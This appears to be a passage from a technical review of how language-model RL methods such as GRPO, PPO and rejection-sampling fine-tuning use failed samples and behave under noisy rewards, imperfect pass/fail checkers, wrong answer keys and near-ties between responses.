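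Raising the clipping limit can also stabilize entropy, without training on failed samples. PPO-style clipping usually removes the incentive to make a token more likely once its probability reaches 1.2 times its earlier value. Xiong and colleagues raised that limit to 1.28 for RAFT++ on the Llama model. Entropy became more stable, and the modified version outperformed the original late in training. A higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before the incentive disappeared, while one at 0.9 could rise to 1.

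### Groups in which every response fails

Xiong and colleagues then removed different kinds of groups from REINFORCE, using the Llama model. Dropping the all-wrong groups improved training reward by far the most, while dropping the all-correct ones did little. Their REINFORCE has no baseline, so it gives all four responses in an all-wrong group a weight of −1, whereas GRPO gives them zero. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from implicitly filtering out all-wrong groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds little.

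All-wrong groups should help on average. With fresh samples, a group size of four and a pass rate of 0.1, they make up 66% of groups and contribute 36% of REINFORCE's average step towards a higher pass rate. The harm must therefore come from noise or from reusing the samples. When training lowers the probability of four wrong responses to a hard prompt, other responses become more likely, and nearly all of those may be wrong too.

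Filtering can't fully explain GRPO's advantage either. Subtracting the group mean also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, yet the version of REINFORCE that only subtracted the mean moved further from the starting model without getting a higher reward. Filtering and subtracting the mean weight mixed groups differently. If one response in four passes, REINFORCE with filtering gives weights of 1, −1, −1 and −1, while subtracting the mean gives 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The ablation doesn't show whether this explains the difference in results.

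### Why expert iteration won one comparison and lost another

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues found that expert iteration, which trains on the winning samples, beat PPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues found that PPO did better on the same problems.

| | Havrilla and colleagues | *Echo Chamber* |
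|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 150M, pre-trained from scratch on mathematics |
| Expert iteration samples per question, each round | 96 | 64 |
| PPO samples per question | 4 | 8 |
| Starting point for PPO | Model fine-tuned on worked solutions | Pre-trained model |
| Starting point for each round of expert iteration | Pre-trained model | Pre-trained model |
| Accuracy of expert iteration | 48% (7B), 53% (13B) | Below 45% |
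| Best accuracy of PPO | 46% (7B), 51% (13B) | 60% |

The last column gives the accuracies for a model pre-trained on eight passes through TinyGSM, a collection of 12.3 million synthetic school maths problems with solutions written as Python code.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suspect that expert iteration fell behind because every round restarted from the original model. But Havrilla and colleagues also restarted each round and found it crucial for good results, so restarting alone can't explain the reversal. The studies differed in other ways too. Havrilla and colleagues gave expert iteration many more samples per question than PPO, and trained PPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The model in *Echo Chamber* was about 50 times smaller than the smaller Llama and had already seen millions of solutions to very similar problems. PPO may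 have had less to gain there from exploring and more from repeating a format that worked. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their results are weak evidence about the value of failed samples.

The two studies provide better evidence about variety. Havrilla and colleagues measured how often at least one of 96 attempts was right. For the 7B model, this was 72% after supervised fine-tuning, 80% after expert iteration, and 77% after PPO with the same pass/fail reward. In *Echo Chamber*, PPO made the model write almost all its solutions in one format within the first pass through the data, while expert iteration caused only a mild shift. So training only on correct solutions doesn't always make a model repetitive. Both versions of expert iteration removed duplicate solutions and restarted training from the original model each round, which limits the advantage a response gains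 from being sampled often. RAFT++ continues training from its latest policy, so a response that is common early can become more common each round.

### Training on failures alone

The most direct test of what failures contribute is to train on nothing else. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, sampling eight responses to each. One run used only the correct responses, with weight 1, and another used only the incorrect ones, with weight −1. The researchers measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right:

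| Training signal | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Passes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
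| Passes at a tenth of the weight of failures | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

A model trained only on wrong answers came within about two points of the best method on a single attempt. Training only on right answers did best on a single attempt at the two sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC, but with 256 attempts it fell below the untrained model on AIME, AMC and MATH. The ten-point gap on AIME between the two kinds of training at 256 attempts is only three problems, because the test has 30. The pattern on MATH is more reliable because that test set is far larger.

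Zhu and colleagues explain the difference token by token. Rewarding a right answer raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of every alternative, including those that would have led to other right answers. Penalising a wrong answer lowers the probability of its tokens and raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the policy shifts mostly towards tokens that were already likely. Entropy stayed close to its original level when the model trained on wrong answers and dropped quickly when it trained on right ones, with PPO and GRPO in between.

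This accurately describes a single sample, but it can't be a difference between the two objectives. As in the example with A, B and C, the two kinds of update have the same average if the samples are fresh and the method weights whole responses equally. The experiment met neither condition, because it took several steps on each batch and divided each response's update by the response's length. Failures-only training also has less to train on as the model improves, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. The results support the claim that real training runs lose less variety when failures supply most of the signal.

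Differences between the models may explain why this run succeeded even though Xiong and colleagues found that all-wrong groups were harmful. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt before training, so when training suppressed one answer, the next most likely answer was often right. The Llama model in the other experiment averaged only 13% before training. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighting for models with a strong prior, such as Qwen's.

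Qwen3-4B, a model that can either answer directly or first produce a long chain of thought, showed the same dependence on existing knowledge. Training it in the direct mode raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0% with failures only and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% that the original model scored in its thinking mode. Training on passes only gave no improvement. The model evidently had the ability already, but learning to imitate its usual direct answers didn't make it use that ability.

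### Finding where a response went wrong

A pass/fail score applies to the whole response, even if only the last of a solution's ten steps is wrong. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that locating the mistakes in failed solutions made those solutions much more useful.

The researchers first tested training on correct solutions alone. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled new solutions from the fine-tuned models and kept up to four correct ones per problem. Training on these helped about as much as doubling the number of original problems. Even with one solution per problem, a model learned more from its own correct solutions than from those of the stronger models, apparently because its own were easier to fit.

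Training on more of the model's own solutions eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the results worse. The checker tested only the final answer, so some accepted solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps. When the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions, training on those solutions made the model worse, and it produced more of the bad steps itself.

Simply adding failures didn't solve this. Standard DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution did no better than supervised fine-tuning. The method that worked, per-step DPO, builds its pairs differently:

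1. Sample several wrong solutions to a problem.
2. After each step of a wrong solution, sample continuations and estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there with five attempts.
3. Find the first step at which that chance is lowest.
4. Cut the solution off after that step, and use it as the losing response in a pair with a correct solution.

With these pairs, the model performed as well as if it had trained on eight times as many original problems. Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method has the same optimum as advantage-weighted regression applied to individual steps. A step gets a high weight if it improves the chance of success, whether or not the rest of the solution is good.

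The factor of eight refers to the number of problems and excludes computation, and the continuations in step 2 take a lot of computation. They also supply much of the new information, since each one requires another check of a final answer. A single failing response with a single score provided little useful information here. The same technique can also find bad steps in correct solutions, so its focus is more on steps over whole responses than on losing samples over winning ones.

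Some wrong answers are more useful than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret, who found that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. The paper proposes reverse GRPO, which trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning and then uses them as negative examples for the main model. This is almost the opposite of discarding the losing samples, because it uses extra computation to generate more useful ones.

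### Failures from an older policy

Negative weights are riskier when the samples come from an earlier version of the policy. With fresh samples, a wrong response appears less often as it becomes less likely, so training penalizes it less. In a stored batch, it keeps appearing at its old rate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that with rewards of 1 and −1, the failures then push the policy as far as possible from the old one. The objective doesn't limit this, and the model's output eventually degenerates. Early stopping, a KL penalty or a lower baseline can prevent it, but each does so by partly or fully ignoring the failures.

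Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends up. Their method gives each stored response the weight r − V, where r is its reward and V is a baseline that the developer chooses. On fresh samples V has no effect on the average step, but on stored ones it determines the final policy. If each response has its own logit and the old policy's pass rate was p, their theorem gives these results for rewards of 1 and 0:

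| Baseline V | Policy after training to convergence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The old policy restricted to its passing responses |
| Between 0 and p | Passing responses only, with more of the rare ones missing as V rises |
| Equal to p | Only the most common passing response |
| 1 | Depends on the starting policy, and can be a wrong response |

Winner-only training (first row) keeps every passing response. Ordinary mean-centring (third row) discards all the variety among the right answers when the data is stale. Failures-only training (last row) can end on a wrong response, because stored failures push hardest against the mistakes the old policy made often, and a rare mistake may gain the probability that the common ones lose.

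With graded rewards, collapsing onto a common response can also lower quality. Suppose the old policy gave an excellent response (reward 1.0) 5% of the time, a good one (0.8) 55% of the time and a useless one (0) the other 40%. The mean reward is 0.49. With V at the mean, training converges on the good response and eliminates the excellent one, so later rounds can't recover it. With V = 0, the excellent response's share doubles to about 10% in the first round and can keep growing.

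Arnal and colleagues prove that any baseline V below the old policy's average reward gives a new policy at least as good as the old one. A cautious, lower baseline also worked better in their experiments with an 8B Llama model and a 3B Qwen model. However, setting V very low makes learning much slower.

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to the weight of every stored response, good or bad. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out, this is the same as adding a supervised loss that trains the current policy to imitate the old one. The method therefore protects against stale failures by keeping the current policy close to the old policy that produced them.

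An outside test of Asymmetric REINFORCE gave mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO on seven math benchmarks, using stale samples. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 to GRPO's 46.4 and led by 3 to 9 points on MATH500, Olympiad Bench, Minerva Math and GSM8K. GRPO led by 1 to 5 points on AMC23 and both years of AIME, but those three sets are so small that each lead amounts to fewer than two problems.

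## Random noise in the rewards

An AI judge may give the same answer a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow, and two human raters may disagree about which of two answers is better. Errors like these are random noise if they are unrelated to the content of a response. Noisy scores produce noisy updates under every rule, but the noise cancels out over many updates only under some rules.

### Weights proportional to the score

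Suppose the evaluator returns r + ε instead of the true reward r, where the error ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Subtracting the group's mean measured score gives an advantage that equals the noise-free advantage on average, however large σ is.

Noise can make the weights in any single group badly wrong. It gives each weight a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 1/N) in a group of N, or 0.87 in the running example if σ = 1. If the errors are also normally distributed, the worst response outscores the best about 8% of the time. Averaging over 100 groups reduces the noise to a tenth, so a developer can compensate with more samples or smaller steps.

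Standard-deviation normalisation makes noise matter most in groups where the true rewards differ least. If the true rewards in a group vary as much as the noise does, the measured spread is about 1.4 times the true spread, and the useful part of each weight shrinks to about 0.7 of what it would be without noise. If all the responses are equally good, the entire measured spread is noise, and dividing by it gives the group weights as large as those of a group with real differences. These weights are random and cancel on average, but they add noise to every update.

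### Why the winner's score is too high

If 16 responses are equally good and their scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score is on average 1.77σ too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The same statistics apply to choosing the highest-scoring of several responses.

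Usually the responses also differ in quality. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the group average is

s²/(s² + σ²).

With equal variances, half of the lead is real. For the best of 16 responses, in units of s:

| Noise, σ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
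| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 20% |

Only errors that differ between responses count towards σ here, because an error shared by the whole group doesn't change which response wins.

A winner-only update doesn't use the winner's inflated score, but noise still makes the winner a worse response to imitate. When the noise and the true quality of the responses have equal variance, the top-scoring response of 16 is, on average, about as good as the best of six would be without noise. If the responses are all equally good and equally noisy, each is equally likely to win, so the average update is zero, as it should be.

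Under these assumptions, sampling more responses still increases the real lead, but slowly. The lead is proportional to the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is at most √(2 ln n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. With 256 samples, the lead is therefore at most 3.33 standard deviations without noise, or 2.35 when the noise and the real reward have equal variances.

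The inflation does mislead anyone who measures progress by the winners' scores. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the original on a small set of test questions. For versions adopted in the first round, the improvement on the test questions exceeded the improvement on 600 held-out questions by 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256. Their model of the inflation predicted gaps of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. The predictions were close only on average, and with 16 questions they were several points off in some settings. Scoring the winners again, with errors independent of the first, would give an unbiased estimate of their quality.

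### Responses with noisier scores

Selection causes a more serious problem when some responses have noisier scores than others. For example, a judge might score long responses less consistently than short ones. Suppose half of a policy's responses are short, with a true reward of 1 that the judge always reports correctly. The other half are long, with a true reward of 0.5 and noise of σ = 1. A long response wins about 50% of the time in a group of four and about 93% of the time in a group of 16. Winner-only training with large groups would therefore teach the policy to write long responses, even though they are worse. Mean-centred weights would favour short responses on average, because the average weight for each kind of response depends only on its average score.

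Exponential weights have a similar bias. For normally distributed noise,

E[exp((r + ε)/β)] = exp(r/β) · exp(σ²/(2β²)).

If every response is equally noisy, the second factor multiplies all the weights equally and cancels when the weights are compared. If only one response is noisy, with σ = 1 and β = 0.5, its expected weight is 7.4 times what it should be. This has the same effect as adding σ²/(2β), or one point, to its reward.

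Dividing by the group's total weight reduces the bias, because no response can get more than the whole. The table below shows what happens to one noisy response in a group of four equally good ones, if the other three have exact scores:

| Rule | Fair value | Average value with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred advantage | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential weight relative to the others, β = 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 |
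| Exponential share of the group, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Winner-only share | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The noisy response is selected as the best sample whenever its error is positive, which is half the time. It would still be selected half the time in a group of 16, where its probability would be only 0.06 if every response were equally likely to be selected.

In general, a weighting rule favours responses with noisy scores if its weights rise faster and faster with the score, and penalises them if the weights level off. Clipping and log-sigmoid rewards make the weights level off, so the policy learns to avoid responses with noisy scores. This is the more cautious behaviour, though whether it is desirable depends on the task.

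Even when cancellation works, exponential weighting produces very uneven weights. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the weighted average over a large batch of equally good responses is only about as precise as an equally weighted average over 2% of them. At β = 1, the figure is 37%.

The preference for lucky outcomes also appears when the randomness is in the task. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study methods that imitate recorded runs with a chosen return. In their simplest example, one action always earns 1, and another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the data contains the two actions equally often, a third of the runs that earned 1 used the second action. A policy that imitates those runs also chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general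 result as favouring actions with a high upper tail over those with a high average.

Paster and colleagues corrected for luck by grouping runs that differ only by chance and replacing each run's return with its group's average. On a gambling task, their method earned the maximum of 1.0, while ordinary imitation of high-return runs earned −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, their method scored 0.81 and ordinary imitation scored 0.57. For language models, the equivalent is to score each response several times and select by the average score.

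### What repeated wins reveal

Noise in the rewards arguably restores some of the information that winner-only training discards. With noisy scores, a response better by 0.1 beats its rival only slightly more than half the time, while one better by 2.0 nearly always wins. A response's win rate over many independent scorings therefore shows how much better it is.

With one kind of noise the match is exact. A Gumbel distribution is roughly bell-shaped with a longer upper tail, and an error with scale 1 stays below t with probability exp(−e⁻ᵗ). The probability that response i gets the highest score is

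∫ e^−(t − rᵢ) exp(−Σⱼ e^−(t − rⱼ)) dt = exp(rᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).

If the evaluator repeatedly scored the four responses in the example with Gumbel noise of scale 1, the responses would win 44%, 40%, 10% and 6% of the time. These are the exponential shares at β = 1, and noise of scale β gives the exponential shares at that β. Winner-only training on those results has the same average weights as exponential weighting on the true rewards, and the developer never needs to see a numerical score.

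Keeping only which response scored higher loses little information when the noise is large. In an example where the true rewards of the top two responses differ by 0.1, the better one scores higher 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 scorings before that rate's difference from 50% is twice its standard error. Averaging the measured score differences would take about 1,300 scorings to reach the same threshold.

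The argument assumes that an evaluator makes a new error each time it scores a response, but many evaluators repeat their errors. A reward model or a fixed set of unit tests gives the same text the same score every time. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.2, that response can beat a slightly better one every time, no matter how many comparisons are made. Some averaging still happens, because policies produce many versions of a similar answer and a reward model's errors may vary somewhat between them. This averaging doesn't remove the errors that the versions share.

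Using several judges reduces noise only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Averaging nine independent judges would cut the noise to a third of a single judge's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, which would cut the noise only to about 71%.

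Neither winner-only nor magnitude-weighted training can average away a repeated error, but with magnitude weighting, a small error changes the weights only slightly. An error of 0.2 changes a mean-centred weight by at most 0.2, whereas it can change a winner-only weight from 1 to 0.

### Wrong verdicts from pass/fail checks

A pass/fail checker can only err upwards on a wrong response and downwards on a correct one, so its errors can't average zero for each response. Let a be the false positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong response, and b the false negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the true reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average measured reward is 1 − b for correct responses and a for wrong ones. Both cases fit the line

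a + J·r, where J = 1 − a − b.

Suppose a checker passes wrong responses at rate a and fails correct ones at rate b, and let J = 1 − a − b. If the true pass rate is p, the average measured reward is a + J·p. For a response with true reward r, subtracting this baseline leaves J(r − p) on average, which is J times the correct advantage. Random errors therefore shrink the average update without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. A checker with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 has J = 0.7. At J = 0 it passes correct and wrong responses equally often, and below zero it passes wrong responses more often.

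*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for mean-centred advantages. For standard-deviation normalisation, it derives a second factor, the true spread of the rewards divided by the measured spread. Winner-only training also starts with an average step J times the step it would take with clean rewards. It gives accepted responses a weight of 1, so a response's average weight is its chance of acceptance, a + J·r, and the constant a adds nothing to the average step on fresh samples. With pass/fail rewards, it therefore avoids the bias towards noisy scores. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) also defends imitating successes, arguing that such methods "count on luck" only when their definition of success differs from the actual objective.

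For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the effects depend on the pass rate as follows:

| True pass rate | Step size relative to no errors, mean-centred | Step size relative to no errors, GRPO | Correct responses among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 99% |

The last column is the accuracy that winner-only training would reach if it perfectly imitated one large batch. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, more than half of the "winners" are wrong. If each round draws new samples and new errors, it multiplies the odds of a correct response by (1 − b)/a, or 8, so accuracy goes from 10% to 47%, then 88%, then 98%. But if the checker makes the same mistakes every time, it accepts every response that survived the first round, and accuracy stays at 47%.

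### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow GRPO's average update over a whole training run. In their simplest case, the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong response, and the pass rate changes at the rate

dp/dt = η J p²(1 − p)²/√(q(1 − q)),

where η is the learning rate and q = a + J·p is the measured pass rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides where training ends up. If J is positive, the pass rate approaches 1, however noisy the checker is. If J is negative, it approaches 0. Rad and colleagues describe this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its fate, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

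They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They flipped each response's verdict independently at set rates, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
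| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would ever catch up. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction better than the claim that the endpoint stays the same.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their late-stage formula predicts slower progress with false negatives. The early stage explains the result better. On a prompt with a pass rate of 12.8%, their equation predicts progress more than twice as fast when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives. This is because GRPO divides by the spread of the measured rewards, which is large when a checker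 accepts 70% of wrong responses.

A KL penalty changes the conclusion, because errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty. With plain rewards, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). If the pass rate starts at 20% and β = 0.25, it ends at 93% with a perfect checker (J = 1) and 65% at J = 0.5, and further training doesn't close the gap. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise also lowers the final pass rate for GRPO with a KL penalty, though the policy still ends up better than it started.

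In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, the damage varied widely between models, even at the same J. They trained with mean-centred rewards and error rates of a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, so J = 0.3. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 percentage points compared with training on correct rewards, while Qwen3-4B lost 27. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 74.3% to 62.2%. Gupta and Joshi suggest that the training set-up accounts for part of these losses. The experiments used a KL penalty and left out the usual clipping of probability ratios. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points.

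El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction, replacing each measured reward with (measured reward − a)/J. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, mean-centring cancels the a term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, and it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 62.2% to 68.3%. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, and it increases the noise in each update by the same factor. Standard-deviation normalisation would cancel the 1/J factor, so for GRPO they also replace the measured standard deviation with an estimate of the true one.

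### Errors on single responses and whole groups

J doesn't describe how errors are spread across a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with GRPO on short Python problems, using the fraction of three unit tests passed as the reward. They reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 10% of groups in one condition, and for a randomly chosen 10% of individual responses in another. A single response has the same expected reward in both conditions.

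Qwen3 8B reached a best validation score of 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-response flips. The corresponding scores for GLM4 9B were 0.905, 0.900 and 0.866. Some of these conditions had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within about one point of its score with correct rewards at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%.

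Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one. Flipping a single reward can create an update where there should be none. Suppose all eight responses to an easy problem are correct. GRPO makes no update, even if the whole group is flipped, because the eight rewards are still equal. But if only one reward is flipped, that correct response gets a weight of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. If each reward is flipped independently with 10% probability, 57% of all-correct groups of eight contain at least one flipped reward.

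### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that a model could learn mathematics even when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, reversing the reward for every response to each affected question. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. Training failed when the rewards for 50% of questions were reversed. This fits the theory, since J is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

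*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on problems whose answer keys were all wrong, and accuracy was 8–10 percentage points lower than with correct keys. They made the wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, after finding that about 16% of the "wrong" answers in an earlier dataset were right. Accuracy was about the same as when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box.

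The two results conflict much less when the error rates are similar. Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys lowered scores by about 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and by a little over 3 points on MATH-500 at 50%. Lv and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points at a 40% flip rate. The 8–10 point drop comes from a dataset with no correct keys.

The two kinds of error also reward different responses. When a question's rewards are flipped, every wrong answer to it is rewarded. These answers may have little in common, and the correct rewards on the other 60% of questions outweigh the flipped ones. A wrong key rewards only one particular wrong answer. If the model rarely gives that answer, every response in most groups fails, and those groups have no effect. But Zhu and Kang chose wrong answers that the model already tended to give, so training strengthened its existing mistakes. Its average reward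 in training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones.

Errors in an answer key also repeat whenever a problem is reused. Zhu and Kang trained on the same problems three times with the same wrong answers, so more training could not average out the errors. They criticise Lv and colleagues for randomly flipping rewards when most real checkers are deterministic. In a test with human mistakes, they used 600 database questions and corrected the 62% of reference answers that were wrong. Models trained on the original answers scored 5.7–12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. A correction based on error rates did not reliably help, even when it was given the true error rate for synthetic wrong keys.

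The high accuracy with 40% flips may also be due more to the model's existing reasoning ability than to its tolerance for noise. Lv and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2%. Most of its improvement evidently didn't require accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where J is still 0.4.

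### Comparisons under the same noise

No published experiment appears to have compared winner-only weights with magnitude-based weights under the same injected noise. The studies that randomly flip the checker's verdicts all use GRPO, PPO or closely related methods, and the studies that compare the two kinds of weighting leave the verdicts unchanged.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) made a comparison of the second kind, training Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task with the same prompts and checker for both methods. GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 8 to 11 percentage points, and repeating the rejection sampling for three rounds closed only about 30% of the largest gap. Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller difference on mathematics, so even without added noise the result depends heavily on the task and set-up.

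Gupta and Joshi describe a closer test, in which a model learned from its own majority answers with help from a weak checker. Only 25–39% of the answers that the checker accepted were right. Adjusting the weight of each vote to reflect the checker's verdicts beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the verdicts to discard answers made results worse. This supports soft weights over hard selection when an evaluator is unreliable. However, the checker's errors arose naturally and may not have been random, and the experiment changed how the method chose its labels instead of how it weighted the responses.

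An experiment should test false negatives and false positives separately, because the two methods respond to them differently. If a checker wrongly rejects one of eight correct responses, winner-only training imitates the other seven and loses very little, while GRPO strongly lowers the probability of the rejected one. If the checker wrongly accepts one of eight wrong responses, both methods reinforce the mistake, with a weight of 1 in winner-only training and 2.65 in GRPO.

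## Near-ties between samples

In a near-tie, the top rewards in a group differ by too little for the evaluator to rank them reliably. Suppose two responses have true rewards that differ by 0.1, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, so the worse response scores higher 44% of the time. If the true rewards differ by 1.0, the worse response scores higher 8% of the time.

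Winner-only training makes a full-strength update for both the near-tie and the wide gap. Over many similar pairs, most of the near-tie updates cancel, leaving a net push towards the better response of about 11 updates in every 100, compared with 84 for the wide gap. Plain mean-centred advantages shrink with the measured margin, but in a near-tie that margin is mostly noise. It averages 0.57, compared with 1.05 for the wide gap, so a typical near-tie weight is still about half the size of a wide-gap weight.

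A wrong pick in the near-tie loses only 0.1 of reward. It happens 44% of the time, so the average loss is 0.04. The average loss peaks at about 0.12 for gaps near 0.5, where mistakes are both fairly common and fairly large, and falls to 0.08 at a gap of 1.0.

### When the same trait breaks every tie

Picking either of two equally good responses does no harm in a single case, but if the evaluator slightly favours an irrelevant trait, many such picks can steadily push the policy towards it. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the longer one gets a bonus of 0.1. With the same noise as before, the longer response wins 56% of the time. Over 10,000 such ties, winner-only training imitates the longer response about 1,100 more times than the shorter one, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 100.

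This table compares the average push towards length from one tie with the average push towards quality from one pair whose true rewards differ by 1.0:

| Length bonus | Noise in each score | Longer response wins | Relative push, winner-only | Relative push, plain advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 56% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.1 | None | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 1.3% | 1% |
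| 0.01 | None | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Random noise in the reward model helps winner-only training here, because it stops the length bonus from deciding every tie. Without that noise, even a bonus of 0.01 can count as much as a real difference of 1.0. Plain advantages keep the push towards length in proportion to the bonus but don't remove it, so 1,000 ties with a bonus of 0.1 still push as hard towards length as 100 pairs with a real gap of 1.0 push towards quality.

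### An early test in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber compared the two kinds of target in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They trained one Hex network on the single move that the tree search chose in each position, and another on the search's whole distribution over moves, in which a move's share depends on how often the search explored it. The second network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, or about a 57% win rate against the first. The two networks had similar error rates when predicting the search's moves.

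The researchers explain that training on the whole distribution makes the penalty for a mistake depend on how much the mistake matters. If two moves are about equally strong, the search gives them similar weight, and the network receives only a small penalty for preferring the wrong one. A network that learns only from chosen moves is penalized as much for that as for a blunder. Training on the whole distribution therefore lets the network trade some accuracy on unimportant choices for accuracy on critical ones.

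This is good evidence against treating near-ties as clear wins. However, the target also gave the network information about moves that came third or fourth, which may account for some of the 50 points.

### How normalisation restores full-strength updates

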